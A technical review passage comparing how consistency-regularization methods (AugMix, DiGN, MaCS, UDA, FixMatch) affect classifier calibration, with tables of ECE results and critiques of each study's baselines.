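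*AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark of augmentations for recognizing people by their vein patterns, suggests that mixing different images is riskier for calibration than altering a single image. Single-image augmentations could lower the ECE below that of a standard classifier, to 1.9% with AutoAugment and 2.3% with a related method, KeepAugment. All the mixup-based methods were worse than the standard classifier. AugMix is a single-image augmentation, because it blends an image only with altered versions of itself and keeps the label unchanged. Whether mixup makes networks overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the task. Many of the vein classifiers trained with it were overconfident, whereas mixup usually makes networks underconfident on CIFAR.

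### AugMix in ensembles

Ensembles and AugMix each improve calibration under corruption, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that combining ensembles with data augmentation can make calibration worse. An ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidence, and is lower when they rank different classes first, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident and harms it when they are underconfident, as they are after training on Mixup's averaged labels.

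Wen and colleagues tested two kinds of ensemble with four members each. A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble is a variant that uses fewer computing resources by having its members share most of their weights. The table shows ECE in percent for large Wide ResNets.

| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | Standard | 1.8 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
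| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 6.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| BatchEnsemble | AugMix | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Deep ensemble | Standard | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Deep ensemble | Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble | AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

On corrupted images, AugMix helps in every comparison, and a BatchEnsemble with AugMix is much better calibrated than a standard deep ensemble. Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix combines with ensembles without any calibration issue because it doesn't soften the labels, and their BatchEnsemble plots show no underconfidence. But this doesn't hold in general, since their table shows that AugMix raises the deep ensemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.1%. The table doesn't show whether that ensemble is overconfident or underconfident, but underconfidence is likely because separately trained networks disagree more than networks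 with shared weights, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence more.

Stickland and Murray trained BatchEnsembles on AugMix images without the divergence term, so their results can be compared with those of Wen and colleagues, who describe AugMix as including it. The standard BatchEnsembles in the two papers have almost the same ECE on corrupted images (12.9% and 13.2% on CIFAR-10-C, 19.1% and 19.9% on CIFAR-100-C). With AugMix, Wen and colleagues reached 2.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 7.1% on CIFAR-100-C, while Stickland and Murray reached 4.4% and 10.7% when all members used the same augmentation strength. Unlike the comparison of single networks, this favours the term. But the architectures, bins and error rates of the standard ensembles differ between the papers, so the comparison is at best a reason to run the missing ablation.

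AugMix's results on corrupted images can also be improved. Wen and colleagues added mixup to it, but only for classes where the network was overconfident on validation data. For BatchEnsemble, this lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 7.1% to 4.4% and raised accuracy from 67.1% to 68.7%. On clean CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. When they applied temperature scaling after the same selective mixup, without AugMix, calibration improved on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

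## Gaussian noise with a KL term in DiGN and MaCS

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) includes the ablation missing from the AugMix study. It reports the ECE of an 18-layer ResNet trained on AugMix images with and without the Jensen-Shannon term. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing alone lowered the ECE from 16.6% to 6.9%, and adding the term lowered it only slightly further, to 6.5%. The term helped much more on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth class of ImageNet. Mixing alone lowered the ECE on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 10.0% to 7.5%, and adding the term lowered it to 1.9%.

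On CIFAR-10-C, the KL term raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.0 points and lowered the ECE by 0.4 points. On ImageNet-100, the changes were 7.0 and 5.6 points. Since accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell on both datasets, the higher accuracy alone could explain the better calibration.

AugMix alters images in many ways at once, which makes its penalty hard to analyse. DiGN and MaCS use the KL divergence with much simpler alterations. DiGN adds Gaussian noise, and MaCS adds mild noise and blur.

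### Noise of varying strength

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed DiGN. Its loss is

L = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + λ · E[KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))],

where p(x) is the prediction on the clean image, δ is Gaussian noise and E is the average over the noise. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is itself random and takes any value from 0 to σ_max with equal probability. In the main CIFAR experiments, the network processes each clean image and three noisy copies, and the penalty is the average of the three divergences. On CIFAR-10, λ and σ_max are both 0.2. As in AugMix, only the clean image enters the cross-entropy, and the printed loss has no fixed target.

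The random strength matters because a network can adapt to one level of noise. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* describes a network trained entirely on images with noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest at a test noise just below 0.05 and higher on both cleaner and noisier images. Leaving half of each training batch clean largely fixed this. With the best noise level for each scheme, CIFAR-10-C accuracy was 80.5% and ECE was 13.2% when all training images were noisy, compared with 85.0% and 9.1% when half were. On ImageNet-100, training only on noisy images gave worse calibration under corruption than standard training (an ECE of 11.7% against 10.0%), while the half-clean scheme lowered the ECE to 6.1%. None of these networks was trained with a consistency term, so the choice of training images alone can change calibration substantially.

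### The penalty for weak noise

For weak noise, the KL term has a simple approximate form, which Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derive in three steps.

1. The divergence is zero without noise and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and no first-order term. For a small change δ to the pixels, KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ. The matrix G is the Fisher information in the input, G = Σ p_k (∇ln p_k)(∇ln p_k)ᵀ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. It measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the pixels change.
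2. The noise is independent in every pixel and has variance σ², so the average of δᵀGδ is σ² times the trace of G, the sum of its diagonal entries. The expected divergence is then about (σ²/2) · tr(G).
3. If σ is uniform between 0 and σ_max, the average of σ² is σ_max²/3. The expected penalty, before multiplication by λ, is therefore about (σ_max²/6) · tr(G).

With σ_max = 0.2, the factor in front of the trace is 0.0067. The approximation leaves out higher powers of the noise, and it is unclear how small these terms are at the strengths used in training (σ_max is 0.6 on Tiny-ImageNet). The formula is therefore more reliable as a description of what the penalty encourages than as an estimate of the penalty's value.

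Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis go on to equate G with the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the two are equal, the KL term penalizes the curvature of the loss around each training image. The general formula for the Hessian has an extra part, though:

H = G + Σ (p_k − y_k) ∇²f_k,

where f_k is the logit of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The extra part disappears if the logits are piecewise linear in the pixels, as they are in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives the Hessian for exactly this case. The equality is reasonable for the residual networks that DiGN uses, but it does not hold in general for vision transformers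 or other networks with smooth activations.

More importantly for calibration, the trace with two classes equals p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit z, so it goes to zero as the prediction approaches certainty, however sensitive the logit remains. *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on continual learning, shows that the second derivatives of the cross-entropy vanish in the same way with any number of classes. For a clean logit of 3, as in the earlier two-class example, doubling all logits would cut this weak-noise penalty by 78%, while halving them would cut it by only 17%.

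Another theorem bounds the change in the loss under a perturbation δ by ‖δ‖ times the norm of the loss gradient plus ½‖δ‖² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, apart from higher-order terms. The Hessian's trace is at least as large as that eigenvalue, so a small trace means a flat loss. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also bound the probability that noise changes the true class's probability by more than a given factor. That bound has little practical value because it contains the constant 2^d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072, so the bound is far above 1 for any change of realistic size.

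The measurements on CIFAR-10 are more convincing. The DiGN network had smaller loss gradients and lower curvature than a standard one, and it kept its accuracy under random perturbations that quickly degraded the standard network. Greater confidence in its predictions could have produced the smaller gradients and lower curvature, but it would not have preserved the accuracy.

### The same noise without the KL term

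To measure the effect of the KL term, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also trained a network without it on the same noisy images and their ordinary labels. They tested on impulse, shot and speckle noise and left out Gaussian noise because the networks had trained on it. The table gives percentages for an 18-layer ResNet, averaged over three training runs.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Clean ECE | Noisy ECE |
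|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.3 | 60.3 | 3.3 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, no KL term | 91.6 | 89.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiGN | 93.6 | 90.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.8 | 30.6 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise, no KL term | 67.8 | 65.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiGN | 72.8 | 68.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

The training noise accounts for most of DiGN's reduction in ECE on noisy images (24.3 of 25.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.7 of 23.7 on CIFAR-100). The KL version is still better than noise alone in every column, and the differences are well above the variation between runs. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it has about half the ECE.

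Besides ECE, the study reports an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each gap by the bin's confidence. Its values suggest that nearly all the miscalibration of these noise-trained networks is overconfidence. If so, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which gives 76.3% without the KL term and 76.2% with it on noisy CIFAR-100 images, and 94.9% and 94.8% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. By this estimate, the KL term hardly changed confidence, and the networks became better calibrated because they were more accurate.

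Some of that accuracy may not be due to the penalty, because the version without the KL term applies the cross-entropy only to noisy images, whereas DiGN applies it to clean ones. This difference in training images probably explains part of the 5-point difference in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. A network trained on labelled clean images and labelled noisy copies would have been a better baseline, especially since the half-clean scheme did much better than the all-noisy one in the 2021 study of adversarial training.

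The comparison also omits temperature scaling. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) argues that researchers need to rescale temperatures before comparing the confidence of differently trained models, and here it could change the conclusion. Without the KL term, the CIFAR-100 network is overconfident by about 10.3 points on clean images and 10.8 on noisy ones. A single temperature fitted on clean data suits an error that is nearly the same on both. If the correction lowered confidence equally on clean and noisy images, about 0.5 points of overconfidence would remain under noise. The same calculation leaves 2.4 points for DiGN, and on CIFAR-10 it leaves 0.8 for both networks. These rough estimates give no sign that the KL term improves calibration under noise beyond what a temperature could achieve, though its advantage in accuracy would remain.

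Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also tested the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of KL. KL gave the lower RMS calibration error under noise in all four comparisons, for example 9.0% against 12.0% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. The difference may come more from the strength of the penalty than from its form. For two similar predictions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about a quarter of the KL divergence, and they report no separate tuning of λ for it. Keeping KL but cutting λ to a quarter has a similar effect on accuracy to switching divergences. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, KL with a λ of 0.05 and one noisy copy reached 89.1%, and the Jensen-Shannon version reached 89.3%.

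### Other corruptions

Shot noise and speckle noise closely resemble Gaussian noise. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* warns that leaving Gaussian noise out of the test is not enough, because training on it also affects performance on other kinds of noise. Blur, weather and digital corruptions are a harder test for DiGN. The next table gives RMS calibration error in percent over all corruptions except Gaussian noise. The last column covers networks trained with both DiGN's KL term and AugMix's Jensen-Shannon term.

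| Data | Network | Standard | AugMix | DiGN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 17.1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-18 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 28.6 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

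DiGN is better calibrated than standard training in all six rows, but AugMix is better calibrated than DiGN in five of them. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, the calibration error is 19.2% for DiGN, 2.7% for AugMix and 5.5% for the two combined. With the Wide ResNet, DiGN has the lower error, at 4.7% compared with 10.1% for AugMix.

AugMix is the more accurate method with both networks (63.2% against 59.2% with the DenseNet, 65.9% against 64.7% with the Wide ResNet), so this reversal must come from a difference in how confident the networks are. On noisy CIFAR-100 images, for example, AugMix raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy from 39.2% to 58.8%, but calibration error only fell from 21.6% to 20.8%. Confidence must have risen about as much as accuracy did, and nothing in either loss prevents that.

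Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy over all corruptions with every network, and usually the lowest calibration error. The clear exception was the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where the combination was 3.4 points more accurate than AugMix but had twice the calibration error.

DiGN also helped much less on larger photographs. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained a 50-layer ResNet and added noise to only 20% of the pixels to keep accuracy high. Across all corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 43.7% and RMS calibration error fell from 39.1% to 37.8%. Calibration error on clean images rose slightly.

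All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For each network, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy on the test set, which should not have been used to choose it. They also chose DiGN's settings for high accuracy on the noise corruptions but left AugMix's λ at its original value of 12, so the comparison under noise favours DiGN.

### Harder alterations and underconfidence

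The same study includes two methods that search for the hardest alteration for the network instead of drawing one at random. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) kept AugMix's random operations but chose the blending weights by gradient ascent to make the mixed image's loss as high as possible. Their training loss includes cross-entropy on the clean and mixed images and a three-way Jensen-Shannon term. They reported only accuracy, which was higher than AugMix's on corrupted images. The other method, TRADES, comes from work on adversarial attacks. Its loss has the same form as DiGN's but replaces the random noise with the worst perturbation within a small radius.

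Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found AugMax badly underconfident. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 15.3%, more than twice that of standard training, and its overconfidence error was zero. With no overconfident bins, average confidence equals accuracy minus ECE, so the network was right 75.5% of the time with an average confidence of only about 60%. On noisy images, its ECE was lower, at 8.3%, because accuracy fell by 19 points and confidence by only 12, not because its confidence estimates improved. If a temperature below 1 removed the underconfidence on clean images, the network would probably be overconfident by about 7 points under noise. TRADES shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with a clean ECE of 16.7% and an overconfidence error of zero.

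A likely reason is that the network can't reliably recognize objects under the hardest alterations, so its clean and altered predictions can agree only if the clean one becomes less certain. The strength of the penalty also matters. For small disagreements, the Jensen-Shannon term in AugMix and AugMax, with a weight of 12, is at least 13 times as strong as DiGN's KL term, with a weight of 0.2, and DiGN's networks stayed overconfident on clean images.

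Wang and colleagues, who introduced AugMax, used a λ of 10 on CIFAR-10 but only 1 for this ResNet on CIFAR-100, because it gave better results. The ECE of 15.3% therefore comes from a weight of 12, which is 12 times theirs. On CIFAR-10, where 12 is close to the recommended value, AugMax still had a clean ECE of 8.7%, all of it underconfidence.

### MaCS adds a margin term

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, combined a KL term with a penalty on narrow decisions. The margin γ is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the network is wrong. The loss is

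L = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − γ)² + 0.5 · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)),

where x̃ is a copy of the image with mild Gaussian noise and blur. The margin penalty is zero once the true class leads by 1. With two classes, a lead of 1 corresponds to a confidence of only 0.73, so this term does not demand very confident predictions.

Khazem removed the loss terms one at a time when training a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The results are for clean test images.

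| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.53 | 19.29 | 2.112 |
| With margin term only | 75.89 | 16.45 | 1.856 |
| With KL term only | 76.21 | 14.32 | 1.623 |
| With both (MaCS) | 77.65 | 12.62 | 1.399 |

The KL term lowers the ECE more than the margin term does, and the two together work best. But an ECE of 12.62% is still poor calibration.

The improvement seems to have come about differently from DiGN's. If these networks are overconfident throughout, adding only the KL term lowered average confidence from about 94.8% to 90.5%, while accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. Most of the fall in ECE would then come from a general reduction in confidence, which temperature scaling would also provide. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the KL term from the effect of training on noisy and blurred copies. The network trained without the term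 never processes those copies, and Khazem did not train a network on them with ordinary labels.

The study also calls for caution because it is a preprint by a single author and some of its results are hard to reconcile. It reports the same average margins, 2.31 for cross-entropy and 3.64 for MaCS, for both a ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt-Tiny. Two networks with such different accuracy are unlikely to agree to three digits on both values, so at least one pair is probably wrong. The text also describes a slight loss of accuracy from the full method in the ablation above, although the full method has the highest accuracy there. Finally, the study confuses DiGN with a different method for vision transformers and does not compare MaCS with DiGN experimentally.

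The baselines are weak as well. Khazem's ResNet-50 started from weights trained on ImageNet, yet with cross-entropy it reached only 63.4% on clean CIFAR-100 and 39.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10. The smaller standard ResNet in the DiGN study reached 75.8% and 77.7% on the same tests. Gains over a weak baseline may not hold for a well-trained network.

### Temperature scaling and training cost

The most useful calibration experiment in MaCS compares the method with temperature scaling, again on clean CIFAR-100 images with the ResNet-50. The table also includes label smoothing, which trains on labels that give the true class slightly less than 100% probability.

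| Training | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.57 | 3.42 | 1.385 |
| Label smoothing | 3.14 | 2.89 | 1.356 |
| Mixup | 7.52 | 2.95 | 1.298 |
| AugMix | 5.83 | 2.76 | 1.275 |
| MaCS | 3.13 | 2.68 | 1.248 |

MaCS has a lower ECE than cross-entropy by 21.4 points before temperature scaling and by 0.7 points after it, so fitting a single temperature after training removes about 97% of the difference. Khazem interprets the remaining lead as a benefit that temperature scaling cannot provide. This is possible, but the unscaled ECE values for cross-entropy and MaCS vary by 0.8 and 0.5 points between runs, and Khazem reports no measure of variation for the scaled values. The 0.08-point difference between MaCS and AugMix is surely too small to be meaningful. MaCS keeps a clearer lead in NLL, but NLL also depends on accuracy,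 which is higher for MaCS (69.2%) than for cross-entropy (63.4%).

For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix on the same dataset, *Beyond One-Hot Labels* reports almost twice this ECE before temperature scaling but nearly the same ECE afterward. Two training set-ups can evidently differ a lot in overall confidence, and temperature scaling removes most of that difference.

Consistency training also takes much longer. Khazem found that, on average over six networks, a training step took 1.96 times as long with MaCS, which processes one altered copy, as with cross-entropy. With AugMix, which processes two, it took 2.97 times as long. Label smoothing took 1.02 times as long and matched MaCS's unscaled ECE, but not its accuracy. The slowdown depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues measured only 1.36 times the standard training time for AugMix on ImageNet, and 1.97 times for AugMax. DiGN with three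 noisy copies needs four predictions per image, but one copy works nearly as well, reaching 67.9% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 images, against 68.5% with three. None of these methods slows down the network after training.

So on clean images, temperature scaling gives nearly all the calibration benefit with almost none of the computation. Khazem did not measure calibration on corrupted images, where a fixed temperature should do worse. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* measured it there, but for adversarial training with very small perturbations instead of a consistency term. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 75% to 83%. Temperature scaling lowered the standard network's ECE from 16.6% to 11.3% and the adversarially trained network's from 10.8% to 6.7%. The adversarially trained network's lead in ECE therefore shrank only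 from 5.8 points to 4.6.

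## Unsupervised Data Augmentation and the effect of sharpened targets

AugMix, DiGN and MaCS apply the consistency term to labelled training images, although the term does not use the labels. Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) applies it to unlabelled data, which is usually far easier to collect. Xie, Dai and colleagues proposed the method for text and images in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019). With 20 labelled film reviews and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, their best classifier misclassified only 4.2% of the test reviews. They did not measure calibration. Later measurements on images showed that UDA networks are very confident even when their accuracy is poor.

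### A fixed target for unlabelled data

Each training step of UDA combines two losses:

1. The network classifies a batch of labelled examples, which gives the ordinary cross-entropy.
2. It predicts the class of each input in a larger batch of unlabelled examples. These predictions become fixed targets.
3. It predicts the class of an augmented copy of each unlabelled input, and the consistency term penalizes the distance from the target.

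The total is

L = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + λ · cross-entropy(p̃(u), p(û)),

where x is a labelled input, u an unlabelled one, û its augmented copy and p̃ the fixed target. Because the target is fixed, the second term trains the network exactly as KL(p̃ ‖ p) would. In the text experiments λ is 1, and with BERT, a pretrained language model, each batch of 32 labelled texts goes with 224 unlabelled ones.

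Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with a graph. Every possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes the right answer, a single labelled example determines the label of every input connected to it. The probability that a new input falls in a piece of the graph without any labelled example is

Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m,

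where P_i is the share of the data in piece i and m is the number of labelled examples. With ten pieces of equal size, this is 12% for 20 labels and 1.5% for 40. More varied augmentations join pieces together, so fewer labels are enough.

The theorem assumes that labels spread through the graph without error, but a real network spreads its mistakes in the same way. In AugMix, every clean image has a label, so the cross-entropy loss corrects wrong predictions on clean images. UDA has no such correction for unlabelled inputs, so if the network misclassifies one, it trains on its own wrong prediction.

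### Paraphrases, replaced words and RandAugment

For text, UDA mostly uses back-translation, in which one model translates each sentence into French and a second translates it back into English. A temperature setting controls how randomly the models sample words. At a temperature of 0 the paraphrases are all identical, and at 1 they are very diverse but barely readable. Xie and colleagues got the best results between 0.7 and 0.9.

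Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, which is a problem when a few keywords determine the topic. For DBpedia, a topic classification dataset based on Wikipedia, UDA instead replaces uninformative words with other uninformative words. It identifies them by their low TF-IDF scores, since the score is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection.

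For images, UDA uses RandAugment, which applies operations chosen at random from a list of 15. Hendrycks and colleagues left five of these operations out of AugMix to avoid overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so that benchmark would be a less strict test of UDA than of AugMix. Xie and colleagues did not test UDA on corrupted images or text.

### Masking and sharpening

The first of two additions that change the targets is confidence masking, which leaves an unlabelled input out of the consistency term if the network's confidence on it is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.5 for ImageNet. Masking selects inputs by confidence alone, so inputs that the network confidently misclassifies stay in the consistency term.

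The second addition is sharpening. UDA makes the target more confident by dividing its logits by a temperature τ below 1, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. On all three image datasets τ is 0.4, so the power is 2.5. A prediction of (0.70, 0.30) becomes

0.70^2.5 / (0.70^2.5 + 0.30^2.5) = 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.049) ≈ 0.89,

which gives a target of about (0.89, 0.11). The network was 70% confident, and the loss trains it towards 89% on the augmented copy without any new evidence about the right answer.

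With two classes, the gradient moves the copy's logit in proportion to the target minus the prediction. The next table shows this change with and without sharpening, for the same original prediction.

| Copy's probability for the first class | Push, target 0.70 | Push, sharpened target 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

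An unsharpened target can lower the model's confidence on the corrupted copy as easily as raise it, and it has no effect once the clean and corrupted predictions agree. With a sharpened target, the KL divergence is still 0.11 nats when both predictions are (0.70, 0.30), so the consistency loss penalizes uncertainty as well as disagreement.

The effect can also build up. The network uses the same weights for the original and the copy, so raising its confidence on one tends to raise it on the other, and the next target is then computed from a more confident prediction. If the network matched each target exactly on both inputs, its confidence would go from 0.70 to 0.89 and then to 0.995. In practice, labelled data and conflicting examples slow this down.

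The masking threshold applies to the prediction before sharpening, so the mask would exclude an input with a confidence of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 but keep it on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues give no threshold or sharpening temperature for text, so it is unclear how far this calculation applies to their text classifiers.

### Training signal annealing

With few labels and a lot of unlabelled text, a network can memorize the labelled examples long before it has learned much from the unlabelled text. Training signal annealing delays this by dropping a labelled example from the loss at any step where the network already gives the right class a probability above a threshold. The threshold rises during training from 1/K, where K is the number of classes, to 1.

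Xie and colleagues compared three schedules on Yelp-5, a set of reviews rated from one to five stars. Halfway through training, the ceiling for five classes is 0.93 with the "log" schedule, 0.60 with the linear one and 0.27 with the "exp" one. They trained a network without pretraining on 2,500 labelled reviews and six million unlabelled ones, and its error rate was 49.06% with the log schedule, 45.41% with the linear one and 41.35% with the exp one.

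Without annealing it was 50.81%, almost the same as the 50.80% the paper reports for such a network without UDA. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the consistency term made no difference in this experiment until annealing limited the labelled loss.

Annealing could also help calibration, because for most of training it limits how confident the labelled examples can make the network. But this limit is gone by the end, and it never applies to the unlabelled loss.

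### Error rates on text

The main experiments on text cover six datasets. The task is to classify reviews as positive or negative in IMDb, Yelp-2 and Amazon-2, to predict the number of stars in Yelp-5 and Amazon-5, and to identify the topic in DBpedia. The table gives error rates in percent. "Adapted" means that BERT-large was first pretrained further on unlabelled text from the same domain.

| Dataset | Labels | BERT-base | BERT-base with UDA | Adapted BERT-large | Adapted BERT-large with UDA | BERT-large, all labels |
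|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 20 | 18.40 | 5.45 | 6.50 | 4.20 | 4.51 (25,000) |
| Yelp-2 | 20 | 13.60 | 2.61 | 2.94 | 2.05 | 1.89 (560,000) |
| Amazon-2 | 20 | 26.75 | 3.96 | 12.17 | 3.50 | 2.63 (3.6 million) |
| DBpedia | 140 | 2.58 | 1.33 | – | – | 0.64 (560,000) |
| Yelp-5 | 2,500 | 41.00 | 33.80 | 32.39 | 32.08 | 29.32 (650,000) |
| Amazon-5 | 2,500 | 44.09 | 38.40 | 37.32 | 37.12 | 34.17 (3 million) |

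With 20 labels, UDA comes close to full supervision on the three two-class tasks, and on IMDb it does better. The star-rating tasks are harder, and once BERT has adapted to the domain, UDA lowers the error by only 0.3 points on Yelp-5 and 0.2 on Amazon-5.

The baselines never use the unlabelled text in the classification loss, and setting λ to zero would remove that text along with the penalty. The table therefore shows the combined effect of extra data, augmentation and consistency. The adapted models are a fairer baseline because they have at least been trained on the unlabelled text.

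Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier's average overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) cannot exceed its error rate. The best IMDb classifier can be overconfident by at most 4.2 points on average, compared with 18.4 for BERT-base trained on the 20 labels alone. On tasks with error rates this low, UDA could make a classifier almost certain of everything and still leave it reasonably well calibrated. On Yelp-5, the limit is 32 points, and UDA hardly changes the adapted model's accuracy, so almost any rise in confidence would add to overconfidence. Yelp-5 would therefore be a good place to start a calibration study of UDA on text.

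### Random words and no unlabelled data

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) examined which parts of UDA matter for text. Their simplest augmentation gives each word a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word from the vocabulary. This often makes the text ungrammatical and may change its correct label. The loss printed in the paper is a plain KL divergence, without sharpening or masking.

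Lowell and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on ten labelled examples per class and repeated each experiment with five different sets of examples. On IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, random replacement matched or outperformed back-translation. On a task about the results of medical trials, back-translation lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 7.5 points relative to ordinary training, while random replacement raised it by 6. They suspect the translation models were responsible, since these had not been trained on scientific text.

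They also applied the consistency term using only the labelled examples. This beat ordinary training except with back-translation on the medical task. On the review datasets, it achieved between 20% and 48% of the improvement gained from the full unlabelled set. For an IMDb model already adapted to the domain, the share rose to 74%. This comparison comes closer to isolating the consistency term, since both models use the same labelled texts. But the baseline did not train on the altered texts with their ordinary labels, so the effect of the term can't be separated from the effect of the new texts.

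The method was less reliable for labelling individual words, as in finding names or medical terms. It helped on two of three datasets and lowered the F1 score on the third by 3.4 to 6.3 points when the unlabelled data was included. In that third dataset, lay workers had annotated the training data and doctors had annotated the test data, and the lay workers marked longer passages. Lowell and colleagues suggest that consistency training made the network rely more on context, which would have magnified this flaw in the labels.

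Lowell and colleagues measured only task performance. Neither their study nor the original UDA study reports an ECE for a text classifier trained with UDA, so how UDA affects the calibration of text classifiers remains an open question.

In their experiments on Amazon reviews, accuracy varied by 17.8 points with ordinary training, depending on which examples had labels, and by 21.4 points when the consistency term was applied only to labelled data. ECE would probably vary a great deal too, so ECE from a single run would be weak evidence. Using the full unlabelled set made accuracy much more stable.

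Random replacement can also remove the words that made a review clearly positive, yet the consistency term still trains the classifier to be as confident as it was on the intact review. As with badly damaged images, this is appropriate only if the classifier can still find the right answer.

### Hard labels and the min-entropy argument

FixMatch, a later method for images, takes sharpening to its limit by giving one class a target probability of 100%. It makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one weakly altered by flipping or shifting and one strongly altered with RandAugment. If the network's confidence on the weak copy is at least 0.95, the class it predicts becomes the label for the strong copy. FlexMatch and FreeMatch do the same with thresholds that adapt during training and accept more images early on.

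Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do not trust what you trust* that this loss rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct.

1. Divide the accepted images into those on which the network ranks the same class first for both copies and those on which the top classes differ.
2. If the top classes are the same, the label taken from the weak copy is also the network's own top class on the strong copy. With q for the prediction on the strong copy, the loss is −ln(max q_k).
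3. This quantity is the min-entropy of q. It is never greater than the ordinary (Shannon) entropy, and it is zero only if the network is completely certain.

For these images, the loss falls whenever the network becomes more confident, whether or not its answer is right. Mishra and colleagues found that, after the early part of training, more than 80% of the accepted images belonged to this group with all three methods. When the top classes differ, the loss can still correct the prediction on the strong copy.

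They add that min-entropy does more harm than Shannon entropy would, because it also pushes hard on uncertain predictions. In the two-class case, at a confidence of 0.55, the push on the logit is 0.45 for min-entropy and 0.05 for Shannon entropy. Early mistakes can therefore become fixed before the network has learned much. Above a confidence of about 0.78 the order reverses, and at 0.95 the pushes are 0.05 and 0.14. This part of the argument applies better to FlexMatch and FreeMatch than to FixMatch, whose threshold excludes any image with an uncertain prediction on the weak copy. In FixMatch, it can matter only if the network's prediction is confident on the weak copy but not on the strong one.

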